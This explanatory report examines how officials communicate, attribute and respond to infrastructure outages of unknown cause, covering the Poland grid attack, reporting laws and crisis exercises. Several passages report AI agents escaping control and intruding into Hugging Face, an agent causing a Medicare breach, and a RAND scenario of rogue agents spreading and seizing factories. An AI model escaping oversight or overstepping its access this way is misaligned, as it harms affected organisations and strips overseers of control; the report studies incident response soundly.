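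Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from AI assistants to news questions for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies, including outdated information, in 20%. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found in August 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of its tests, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

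NewsGuard wrote some of its prompts to elicit falsehoods, so ordinary users would probably see fewer. Both studies also tested models that developers have since replaced with much better ones. The decline in refusals may matter more in a crisis than the error rates, because in the first few hours the correct answer is often that nobody knows the cause.

### Early statements, prepared channels and warnings in advance

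Before officials know the cause, they can still publish useful information about what is affected, where to get help and when to expect an update. Al-Aqidi (2026), in *America’s Outages Expose A Crisis Of Trust*, points out that a warning to stock up on food gives people something to do at once, while news of an investigation does not help a stranded passenger decide whether to leave the airport.

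A hospital whose booking system failed, for example, might first say: "Online booking stopped at 7:40. Emergency care and patient records are working. We do not yet know the cause and are checking for an intrusion. We will post again at 10:00, even if we have nothing new." The promised time gives people a reason to wait. The statement offers no cause, so it cannot fill the gap in people's understanding that lets a false explanation persist (the continued influence effect), but it does make clear that anyone who claims to know the cause is guessing.

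Organisations also need a known place to publish corrections, because false explanations are often attributed to official sources. To Vima's *Fake News και θεωρίες συνωμοσίας γύρω από το μπλακ άουτ* (2025) recounts that during the Iberian blackout of 2025, international media reported that Portugal's grid operator had blamed a "rare atmospheric phenomenon". The company denied saying this. Another story claimed that the president of the European Commission had accused Russia. In November 2026, people shared an invented statement from the head of JPMorgan Chase. If an organisation always announces incidents in the same place, readers can check there whether a statement is real. That channel can also fail, as the Associated Press found in 2013, so an organisation needs a second one with separate passwords and servers.

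Warnings in advance can reach people before a rumour does. On 16 November, Britain's National Grid posted that a predicted power cut on the 19th was false. But preparations also supply material for new rumours. The Journal's *Debunked* (2026) suggests that a British government campaign about emergency supplies may have helped set off that prediction, and that a BBC article about its own blackout plans may have added to it. In 2017, a video that misrepresented a US military radio exercise as a planned blackout drew nearly six million views before Facebook removed it (WFAA's *VERIFY*, 2017). Announcements of exercises should state plainly what will keep working, because keeping the exercises secret would probably look worse when someone found out.

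### The cost of denying an attack too soon

Officials are tempted to rule out an attack immediately when many people suspect one. In Sunnucks (2026), *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware*, Bri Frost of the security firm Cloud Range says the first public statement about an outage "almost always says it wasn't a cyberattack", usually before the investigation has finished. Frost argues that such early denials reduce trust even when they turn out to be right.

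When officials deny an attack after almost every outage, whatever the cause, the denial carries almost no information, and people who ignore it are reasoning correctly. Suppose that 8% of outages are attacks and that officials deny an attack after every accident. If they would also deny 95% of real attacks, then by Bayes' rule a denial lowers the probability of an attack only from 8% to 7.6%. If they would deny only 20% of real attacks, because they normally check first, a denial lowers it to 1.7%.

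Such a denial will also eventually be wrong. At the same 8% rate, an official who denied an attack at the start of 12 separate outages would have a 63% chance of making at least one false statement. In early June 2023, Microsoft's Outlook and cloud services suffered disruptions that could have been mistaken for technical faults. A hacker group claimed to have flooded the services with traffic, and Microsoft confirmed on 16 June that attacks had caused the disruptions, as AP's *Microsoft says early June disruptions to Outlook, cloud platform, were cyberattacks* reported.

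Doug Madory, an internet analyst at Infoblox, gives the public the opposite advice in Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*, which is to assume by default that a failure is an outage and not an attack. This is a sound starting assumption for someone who cannot open their email, but it is less suitable for an organisation responsible for the system. João (2026), in *The Internet Brief #2*, reports that on 16 November 2026, during the same run of accidents, an attacker planted malicious code on the websites of at least 178 organisations through a flaw in Optimizely, a tool for testing web pages.

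The wording of a denial can leave room for false explanations. João reports that on 14 November the Federal Aviation Administration said the root cause of the flight stoppage was unconfirmed, while officials said they had seen no sign of an attack. Both statements would have remained true if investigators had found an intruder a week later. Clayton, the intelligence director, told CNBC, "This is not a cyber attack." Homeland security secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was 98% certain that hackers were not involved. Mullin admitted some doubt, but a percentage is hard to judge unless the official also explains what investigators have checked.

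Cautious wording also has drawbacks. People who already distrust the government may hear "no sign so far" as an evasion, and a headline writer may shorten it to "officials cannot rule out attack". A flat denial would calm more people on the first day, but if it proved false, officials would find it harder to calm anyone in the next crisis, even if their denial was true that time.

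## How do governments decide who or what was responsible?

Governments often take months to name a culprit because a wrong accusation may lead them to punish the wrong country, which is worse than the embarrassment of wrongly denying an attack. They took more than six months after the attack on Poland's energy system in December 2025, and by then experienced investigators had blamed two different Russian agencies.

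### From technical traces to an accusation

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides the work of attributing an attack into three layers. Technicians use log files, malware and network addresses to find out how the intruders got in. Analysts study what kind of operation it was, including how long it took to prepare and which earlier campaigns it resembles. Senior officials judge who was responsible and why. The work doesn't always happen in that order, since a spy may name a suspect before any technician has found the break-in.

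Investigators usually become less certain as the questions become more political. Suppose, hypothetically, that they are 95% sure which servers the intruders used, 80% sure which group controlled those servers, 85% sure that the group belongs to an intelligence agency, and 80% sure that the agency ordered the operation. If each figure after the first assumes that the earlier conclusions are correct, the probability that all four are correct is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.80, or about 52%. A minister who considered only the 95% figure would be far too confident that the agency ordered the operation.

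Rid and Buchanan want senior officials to question the analysis and, if the stakes are high enough, to have a second team repeat it. They also argue that politics determines how much effort an investigation gets, because governments spend more when an attack does more damage. Political events may still outpace the investigation, but given enough time, governments often identify who was responsible. Egloff notes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that investigators have attributed much of the significant cyber activity, contrary to conventional wisdom.

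### Confidence levels and secret evidence

US intelligence agencies distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable a conclusion is. For example, their written standard defines "likely" as a 55–80% chance. Confidence describes the quality of the evidence. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that heads has a 50% chance. A person who has never seen the coin might give the same estimate, but with low confidence, because a few tosses could change it.

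Security companies use similar words without a common scale, so one company's "medium" may not match another's "moderate". In 1951 Sherman Kent, a pioneer of intelligence analysis, asked colleagues what they had meant by "a serious possibility" in an estimate they had all approved. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Governments often cannot publish their best evidence. If officials identified the culprit by reading the attackers' messages, publishing those messages would prompt the attackers to change their methods. The public then gets a conclusion without proof, and the accused government can deny it whether or not it is guilty.

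Rid and Buchanan compare two American approaches. In October 2012 the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later, without explicitly linking the two. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers and described six victims and the data stolen from them. The second approach was more credible, although the prosecutors released less technical detail than a private company, Mandiant, had published about the officers' unit 15 months earlier.

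Rid and Buchanan favour releasing more detail, because outsiders can then improve the analysis and other organisations can look for the same intruders. But publicity also warns the attackers. When the security company Kaspersky exposed a spying campaign called Careto in 2014, its operators dismantled it within an hour.

### The attack on Poland

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national response team, concludes that the aim was purely destructive. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing electricity. At the plant, security software blocked a wiper, a program that destroys files.

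ESET, the company that makes the software, attributed the wiper with medium confidence to Sandworm, a group usually linked to Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. The wiper resembled one that ESET had already tied to Sandworm in Ukraine. Both skip certain folders and treat large files differently from small ones, and the attackers deployed both through the Windows system for managing all of an organisation's computers. ESET also knew of no other group that had recently used wipers in the EU. Dragos, a second security company, which was helping with the response, blamed a group that overlaps with Sandworm with moderate confidence in its report *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*.

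CERT Polska put more weight on the hijacked servers and routers used in the attack, which largely matched those used by a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. Western governments link that group to the FSB, Russia's security service. CERT Polska judged the wiper too unlike Sandworm's earlier ones to place it in the same family, and could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part.

Investigators could reasonably reach different conclusions if they had different evidence. Sandworm has a long record of destructive attacks, while nobody had publicly attributed one to Static Tundra before. Suppose investigators began with probabilities of 80% for Sandworm, 10% for Static Tundra and 10% for anyone else, then found that the servers used in the attack matched Static Tundra's. If such a match would appear in 60% of Static Tundra's attacks, 5% of Sandworm's and 2% of other groups', the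 probabilities would become 39% for Sandworm and 59% for Static Tundra. ESET did not see how the attackers first got in, so it lacked part of this evidence.

Both groups may also have been involved. ESET attributed only the wiper and noted that another group could have broken in and handed over access. ESET had confirmed such handovers to Sandworm in Ukraine in 2025.

On 13 July 2026, 196 days after the attack, Britain and the EU blamed the FSB's Centre 16 for it. Holyrood's *UK sanctions destructive Russian cyber hackers targeting critical services* lists Static Tundra as another name for the centre, so the governments' conclusion agreed with CERT Polska's evidence. A month earlier, President Putin had called such European accusations baseless, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

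The public statements contained no technical evidence about Poland, and one was less precise than the investigators' reports. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* said that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, whereas CERT Polska had described a threat to their heating. The EU sanctioned nine people and four organisations that day, but not Centre 16 itself, as OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* points out.

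### An attack that looked like a contractor's mistake

The attackers also hit a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska did not disclose this until August 2026, in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. At about 7 a.m. on 29 December, a steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the company assumed the contractors had made an error and reported the failure "for informational purposes only". CERT Polska knew about the other attacks that day and treated the failure as a possible attack.

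Much of the evidence was already gone because staff had reset the controllers to their factory settings, which shortened the outage but erased the logs. The intruder was still in the network when the resets began, and later disabled the device used to get in.

Investigators traced the attack back from the damage, using a mobile operator's records and a router at a wind farm that had kept its event log through a factory reset. The attacker had moved from the wind farm into the private mobile network the grid operator used to reach its equipment. A misconfiguration let devices on that network connect to one another, and one of them, at the heating plant, still had its default password. The analysis took more than three months and might never have begun if the company had not reported a failure it believed was an accident.

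### What AI changes

A different wiper destroyed the manufacturer's files, and CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote most of its code. The code had no distinctive features, so it was useless for attribution. Investigators have long relied on programmers' habits and mistakes. But a model may write similar code for thousands of users, so a match between two programs may show only that the same model wrote both.

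An operator may also not know what its own agents have done. If a government had asked OpenAI on the first day whether it was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could have honestly said no.

The developer often holds the best evidence, such as the customer's account records, the instructions given to the agent and the agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that voluntary incident databases usually omit sensitive information such as the chain of thought. Governments may therefore have to ask the developer for evidence, even though it could be liable. If someone runs an open-weight model privately, the developer has no such records.

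Investigators also need different tests to determine why an AI agent acted than to determine a spy's motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action alone does not show that a model was pursuing a goal its developer did not want. In most published cases where researchers looked more closely, they found a benign explanation, such as a misunderstood instruction. Officials therefore cannot know that an AI "went rogue" until someone has investigated why it acted.

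### When a state answers for private conduct

The legal questions depend on whether a state, a company or a criminal caused the harm.

| | State's attack | Company's accident | Criminal's misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The state, to other states | The company, to victims and regulators | The user, to a criminal court |
| What the accuser must usually show | The conduct counts as the state's and broke international law | Carelessness, or breach of a specific duty | Knowledge or intent, beyond reasonable doubt |
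| Possible result | Sanctions or countermeasures | Damages, fines or court orders | Prison, if police can arrest the user |

A state is responsible for its own agencies even when officials exceed their orders. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles, it is also responsible for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for private conduct that it later adopts as its own. The European Union uses the same wording in its *Cyber / Russia* statement, which accuses private groups of operating under Russia's "instructions, direction or control".

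Supporting an armed group does not by itself make a state legally responsible for what the group does. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. The court still did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because the evidence did not show that the United States had controlled the operations in which those abuses happened.

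By that standard, a government would not be responsible for an AI company's accident merely because the company was based in its territory. If its own intelligence service deployed an AI agent, arguing that the agent had exceeded its instructions would be a weak defence, though no court has tested this. States also must not knowingly let anyone use their territory to harm other states. They disagree about what this duty requires online, but a government that knew an agent was attacking foreign hospitals from its territory and did nothing would struggle to show that it had met the duty.

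### NotPetya and the war exclusion

Classification can also determine who pays for the damage. In June 2017, Sandworm spread the destructive software NotPetya through a Ukrainian accounting program, and it reached companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers, who refused to pay, citing a clause that excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents.

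The United States and Britain had publicly blamed Russia's military by the time the courts ruled, but that did not help the insurers. In May 2023 a New Jersey appeals court held that the exclusion did not cover an attack on a civilian accounting company, whoever was behind it. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024. In 2022 the food company Mondelez had settled a similar dispute with Zurich over a claim of about $100 million.

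Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude some state-backed attacks, particularly those that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The policies must also set out how the parties will decide whether a state was responsible. Some model clauses give most weight to the view of the government of the country where the damaged computers are. A company could therefore wait months for a diplomatic decision about who was responsible before its claim is settled, although some clauses let the insurer rely on reasonable inference in the meantime. The exclusion would not apply if the cause turned out to be an AI company's accident.

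### Who must report, and how soon

Most of the main reporting duties begin only when someone has formed a view about the cause.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Does it cover an unknown cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | 15 days after learning of a serious incident; 10 for a death; 2 for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Only if a link to the AI system is at least reasonably likely |
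| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's developer | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Only once the developer knows or suspects that its model was involved |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Rarely |
| US critical infrastructure law of 2022 (CIRCIA) | Covered companies | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Only if the company reasonably believes a covered cyber incident occurred |
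| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule of 2023 | Listed companies | Four business days after judging a cyber incident material | Often |

Two of these duties have uncertain starting dates. The EU moved in 2026 to postpone its rules on high-risk systems, most of them until December 2027. CIRCIA's reporting deadlines won't apply to companies until a final rule from CISA takes effect, and CISA was due to issue that rule by October 2025 but missed the date.

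Suppose the hospital with the missing booking database belongs to a listed American company, and nobody knows whether an intruder, a faulty update or an AI agent deleted the records. The SEC rule handles this fairly well because it depends on how much the loss matters to investors, and the SEC has said an accident can count even without confirmed malice. Under CIRCIA, managers who believed the update was to blame could decide they had nothing to report. The Polish plant's managers reported their incident even though they also blamed an accident.

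SB 53 puts any duty to report on the developer, not the hospital, and the developer may not know that the hospital has a problem. Even a developer that knows the cause may not have to report it, because the law covers only four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require injury, death or catastrophic harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so lawyers could dispute whether it qualified.

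If the hospital were in Europe and its AI system counted as high-risk, the hospital would have to tell the provider about a serious incident immediately. The provider could send the authorities an incomplete first report, but it would have to inform them before altering the system in a way that might affect later analysis of the cause.

The EU's general cybersecurity law, NIS2, is better suited to the first day of a crisis. It requires hospitals and other essential services to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, whatever the cause. They must say whether they suspect malice, but they don't need to be sure.

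### Who should investigate

A company that investigates itself can start at once and knows its own systems, but it has an interest in the result. On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for outside investigations of AI agents that defy human intent. Companies would log all such incidents, and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

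Those researchers would ask whether the agents had deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would also look for the training that had rewarded the behaviour and check whether the planned fix would work. They would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower investigation.

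METR did not get all of this access in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had deactivated the prototype that drove most of the intrusion, so METR could not run it. METR also says it focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. Agents had escaped before then.

Developers have good reasons to limit outside investigators' access. Transcripts of an intrusion can contain working attack methods and customers' data, and training data can reveal trade secrets. Attackers also target outside investigators. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Investigators can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises, as METR did. A developer could also remove dangerous details from the published version while an independent body kept the full one, so that the company alone did not decide what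 counted as dangerous.

Aviation shows one way to handle the conflict between learning from a failure and deciding who is liable for it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the cause of a crash and does not assign legal blame. Manufacturers and airlines supply technical experts to the investigation but cannot send lawyers, and courts cannot admit the board's report as evidence in a damages suit. A similar rule could make an AI developer more willing to share transcripts, although victims would need another way to obtain the facts.

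Aviation also has rules for investigating crashes that may be deliberate. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, many people suspected a bomb or a missile, so the FBI ran a criminal investigation alongside the NTSB's. After 16 months the FBI had found no evidence of a crime. The NTSB took four years to conclude that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded, most likely because of a short circuit. By law, the attorney general can now let the FBI lead the investigation if a crash appears to be a crime.

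AI incidents would be harder to handle this way because there are many more of them and the evidence disappears faster. METR documented 44 cases in one report in May 2026, so an investigating body would need a threshold for opening an investigation. It would also need the power to make developers preserve models they want to retire.

In 2022 the United States created the Cyber Safety Review Board, loosely based on the National Transportation Safety Board, to review cyber incidents. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented a 2023 Chinese intrusion into its email service. It could not compel companies to give evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies, which raised concerns about conflicts of interest. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members in January 2025 while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

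*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a new mechanism for reviewing AI incidents. It recommends that Congress protect whistleblowers at AI companies and fund NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the government's main source of technical expertise. Information-sharing would stay voluntary at first, with a plan ready to make it compulsory if companies stopped cooperating. This approach avoids some early regulation, but officials might find out only after an incident that companies had withheld information.

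Egan and colleagues also recommend working with other countries, including adversaries, on responding to AI incidents as they happen. Rival governments would find it easier to agree on which logs to share and who could inspect them if they did so before one country's AI agent broke into the other's systems.

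## What can responders do before the cause is known?

Britain and the EU took 196 days to say who attacked Poland's energy system, but the people running the damaged plants had to act the same morning. Since 2025, researchers have run simulated crises with officials to see how they make decisions before the cause is known. Emergency services and infrastructure operators also have practical guidance. Most of it deals with cyberattacks, but much of it works equally well after an accident.

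### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Starting in spring 2025, the research organisation RAND ran a table-top exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, for two hours each. The players acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on national security (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

In the first turn, a cyberattack from an unknown source had struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power networks. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country, and an intelligence assessment described similar attacks worldwide.

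The story then moved forward a week. The players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

| Run | Current or former officials | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
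| 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

In every run, the players tried to work out whether China was responsible, because their preferred responses ruled each other out.

| Suspected cause | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and mobilise to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful member |
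| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly send forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing to help search the world's networks. If the cause was a rogue AI and Washington mobilised, China would probably stop talking while the agents spread. If China was the attacker and Washington asked for its help, China would gain time and perhaps learn what American investigators knew. Players in every run therefore wanted a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI to be set up before any crisis.

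When the players could not tell whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures that were disruptive themselves.

### The no-regret actions

The players also looked for no-regret actions and named three:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military systems, such as command and communications
- isolating data centres that might be compromised
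- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

Isolation is the only measure a government could finish on the first day, since strengthening defences mostly takes months. But in every run, players doubted that the United States could shut down selected machines on a large scale. It would need to know which machines were in use and reach the companies that made them, many of which are abroad. The off switches would also have to work on a machine that an intruder already controlled, so some players wanted physical switches. In two runs, players raised concerns about security and civil rights. An attacker might find a way to use the same switches.

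Four discussions can show which questions experienced people ask first and which tools they find missing. All four groups wanted to know who was responsible and to shut down some machines without shutting down the rest. A real committee would probably want the same. We can't learn from the discussions how likely such an attack is, because the researchers invented it, or whether isolation would have worked, because no network or opponent reacted to the players' choices.

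The four runs are also weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, because they shared one scenario, which RAND had built around loss of control. Two thirds of the players were analysts, and the players received a confirmed answer after a week. Hugging Face and OpenAI needed about that long to connect their two incidents, but Spain's search for a cyberattack took 50 days.

A smaller exercise in April 2025 combined the possible causes in one scenario. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a scenario in which ambiguous intelligence suggested that an AI laboratory might have lost control of a system, and signs of foreign interference followed. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. If he is right, responders have good reason to plan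 for effects, such as a hospital losing access to its records, because these are the same whatever the cause.

### Deciding whether it is a crisis

Officials can lose time even when they know the cause. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, RAND Europe, July 2026) reports the results of three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each session had 15 to 20 players, who acted as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks.

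The players knew what was happening but had no agreed threshold for calling it a national crisis. They spent time debating whether it was one or a routine operational problem. They also had no survey of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first.

The governments also depended on the developer's account of how dangerous the model was, because they had no reliable way to test it themselves. In the story, the state had funded and publicly backed this developer, so acting against it meant admitting the state's own failure. Then a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the governments lost most of their leverage. Australia's government was similarly dependent in September 2026, when it learned of the Medicare breach from the company whose agent had caused it.

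Shamir and colleagues list agreed thresholds and independent technical staff among the priorities, and suggest using public funding and contracts to get more information from developers. A threshold works best in the first hours if it refers only to effects, because nobody has to find the cause first. For example, ministers might meet whenever three hospitals lose their patient records for more than four hours. If the threshold is too low, though, ministers would have to meet after every bad software update.

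### War games with an uncertain attacker

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran three war games about deadly cyberattacks on the United States. Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri published the results in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (September 2025). At the end of each game, the researchers asked the players whether the country was at war.

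| | Russia game | China game | Iran game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented attack | Winter blackouts | Poisoned water in Chicago | Flood from the Hoover Dam |
| Deaths | A few, indirectly | Tens | Thousands |
| Evidence about the attacker | Two security companies disagreed | Low confidence | High confidence |
| Players who said "at war" | 6 of 10 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 9 |

Uncertainty about who had attacked slowed the players in the Russia and China games. One said they had to "hurry up and wait". Some players in the Russia game wanted to accuse Moscow before they were certain, because a delay might invite another attack. Others asked how they could justify force to their allies when the evidence was uncertain. In the Iran game, players called for military strikes at once.

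Comparing the games does not isolate the effect of doubt, because the number of deaths and the strength of the opponent also changed. The players' own explanations are better evidence, since several said they held back because they were uncertain. Harding and colleagues want to run 30 to 40 more games to separate these factors.

Waiting for evidence may also do less harm than the players feared. Those in cyber roles warned that a counterattack on Russian infrastructure would take weeks to prepare, so officials could use that time to investigate.

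Most of the CSIS players said the attacker's intent did not matter, whereas RAND's players wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. The scenarios probably explain the difference. CSIS offered hostile states and activists as suspects, so its players did not have to consider an AI agent that attacked without anyone ordering it to.

That possibility is a problem for a policy Harding later proposed to Congress. In *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity*, Harding argues that the United States should announce that it will assume any cyberattack on critical infrastructure is meant to be destructive. This would make it harder for states to exploit doubt about their intentions. But if a runaway test like the one that reached Hugging Face hit a water company, officials following this policy would treat it as a hostile act, and they would still have to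 find out whose agents were involved.

### Isolate, retaliate or wait

Officials can use a decision table to choose an action without settling on a cause. The probabilities and losses here are invented. The expected loss of an action is the average of its losses under the three causes, weighted by the probability of each cause. For waiting, it is 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 100 = 54.5.

| Action | State attack (50%) | Accident (30%) | Rogue AI (20%) | Expected loss |
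|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the affected systems | 20 | 20 | 20 | **20** |
| Retaliate against the suspected state | 10 | 200 | 200 | **105** |
| Wait | 60 | 15 | 100 | **54.5** |

Retaliation has by far the highest expected loss, even though a state attack is the most likely cause and retaliation is the best response to one. If p is the probability of a state attack, the expected loss from retaliating is 10p + 200(1 − p), which is less than 20 only when p is above 180/190, or about 95%. The chain of reasonably confident judgements in the previous section, from servers to the agency that gave the order, gave a probability of only 52%.

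The threshold depends on the losses. If isolation cost 40 instead of 20, retaliation would become the better choice at about 84%.

Strictly speaking, isolation is a low-regret action here. Officials who isolate lose 5 more than if they had waited when the cause is an accident, and 10 more than if they had retaliated when it is a state attack. They therefore lose at most 10 more than they would have with the best action, compared with up to 80 more if they wait and 185 more (190 − 5) if they retaliate.

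Isolation also makes fast attribution less urgent. If officials knew the cause before acting, they could choose the best action each time and would lose 13.5 on average, only 6.5 less than by isolating at once. If they had no way to isolate, knowing the cause would cut the expected loss by 25, from 54.5 to 29.5. RAND's players wanted both faster attribution and better means of shutting systems down, and on these numbers better means of shutdown would reduce the need for faster attribution.

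These probabilities suit a crisis in which hijacked machines have killed people. The invented priors used earlier for an ordinary outage were 90% for an accident, 8% for an attack and 2% for a model failure. With those priors, the average loss is 20.3 from waiting and 20 from isolating, so a company that isolated itself at every outage would gain almost nothing.

The table also covers only a single choice, but officials can isolate systems today and retaliate next month. Being able to retaliate later strengthens the case for isolation, unless the delay encourages an attacker to strike again.

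### Protecting life and working by hand

Emergency managers often start dealing with an incident's consequences before anyone suspects a computer problem. FEMA's *Planning Considerations for Cyber Incidents* (2023), written with CISA, warns that finding the cause may take days or months, so it has emergency managers handle the consequences while specialists investigate.

One of its scenarios begins with a customer whose tap water smells of bleach. An inspector measures the water by hand and finds too much chlorine, although the control system shows normal levels. The water company suspects tampering and needs time to confirm it, but immediately tells customers not to drink the water, even after boiling. The measurement alone justifies the warning, because the chlorine is equally harmful whether it came from an intruder or a broken valve.

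Planners following the guide also note which services would stop at once and which would keep running until a battery or tank ran out. Responders can use this to decide which sites to help first. A clinic with four hours of battery power can wait while a crew takes a generator to one with 20 minutes.

The next step is to keep essential work going without the failed system. For the hospital with the missing booking database, that means using paper records and a recent list of appointments printed before the failure. In May 2026 CISA began the CI Fortify initiative to prepare infrastructure companies to work this way. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA advises them to assume that telephone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable in a conflict, and to plan for weeks or months of isolated operation. The American Hospital Association (2026) notes that isolation could let essential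 services continue instead of shutting down completely. Staff need to practise, because many will never have done the job without a computer.

### Isolating in steps

Isolation does not have to happen all at once. In July 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre published guidance with CISA, the FBI and other partners on separating the systems that run physical equipment from all other networks. Its example is a fictional electricity transmission company with a five-step plan:

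1. Stop remote workers from reaching the control systems.
2. Stop remote access to them from the company's own sites.
3. Cut all connections between the office and control networks.
4. Cut the less important connections between control networks.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The company decides in advance what would trigger each step. Suppose the first two steps together cost 1 and halve the losses that waiting would bring in an attack or with a rogue AI. The expected losses would then be:

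| Action | Ordinary outage | Crisis in the decision table |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 20.3 | 54.5 |
| Cut remote access only | 17.9 | 30.5 |
| Isolate fully | 20 | 20 |

Cutting remote access is the best choice in the ordinary outage, and full isolation is best in the crisis. The cost of 1 for cutting remote access may be too low if the supplier's engineers need that access to make the repair.

A gradual plan is compatible with CISA's advice on ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, if operators take the early steps as the threat rises, then disconnect all the affected machines together once they find an intruder. CISA's *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!* recommends coordinating the disconnection because an intruder who notices the first machines going offline may spread the ransomware before the rest are disconnected.

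Some organisations cannot fully isolate themselves because their service depends on the internet or on equipment spread over a wide area. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises them to strengthen the boundary around their control systems and prepare to rebuild quickly. Isolation also brings risks, because isolated machines miss security updates and staff have to move files on portable drives that may carry malware.

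### How a shutdown can start another cascade

Control systems often rely on the office network for basic services, such as checking user accounts, finding other machines' addresses and synchronising clocks. If a company cuts the link between the two without replacing these services, a pump that was working may stop. The Australian guidance recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because a test of one system may miss something it shares with the others.

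Other companies may also depend on the link. A power station that disconnects from the grid's dispatch centre may have to report its output by telephone. The centre could handle calls from one station, but might not keep up if 50 disconnected in the same hour. They would also compete for the same repair contractors and fuel deliveries.

The data centres on the RAND players' list need similar care. Cutting a data centre's network connections contains an intruder and leaves the power on, while switching the building off removes its demand from the grid. The grid coped when Virginia's data centres disconnected in July 2026, but an emergency order to switch off every suspect data centre in a region could remove more demand at a worse time. Officials would need to warn the grid operator and stagger the shutdown.

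Reconnection needs the same caution, since a rush of returning users can overload a system that has just recovered. After the outage of its classified network in November 2026, the NSA staggered employees' arrival times for this reason.

### Restoring service without destroying the evidence

Restarting a failed computer is often the quickest way to get it working, but it erases the computer's memory. Some malware exists only in memory, which may also hold the only record of which programs were running and what they were connected to. CISA therefore advises victims to disconnect a machine from the network and leave it on, and to switch it off only if they cannot disconnect it any other way.

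Losing evidence can make it harder to judge whether a restored system will keep working, as well as harder to convict an attacker. At the Saudi refinery, disconnecting the safety controller's processors cleared their memory, and the intruders stayed in the network until a second shutdown exposed them.

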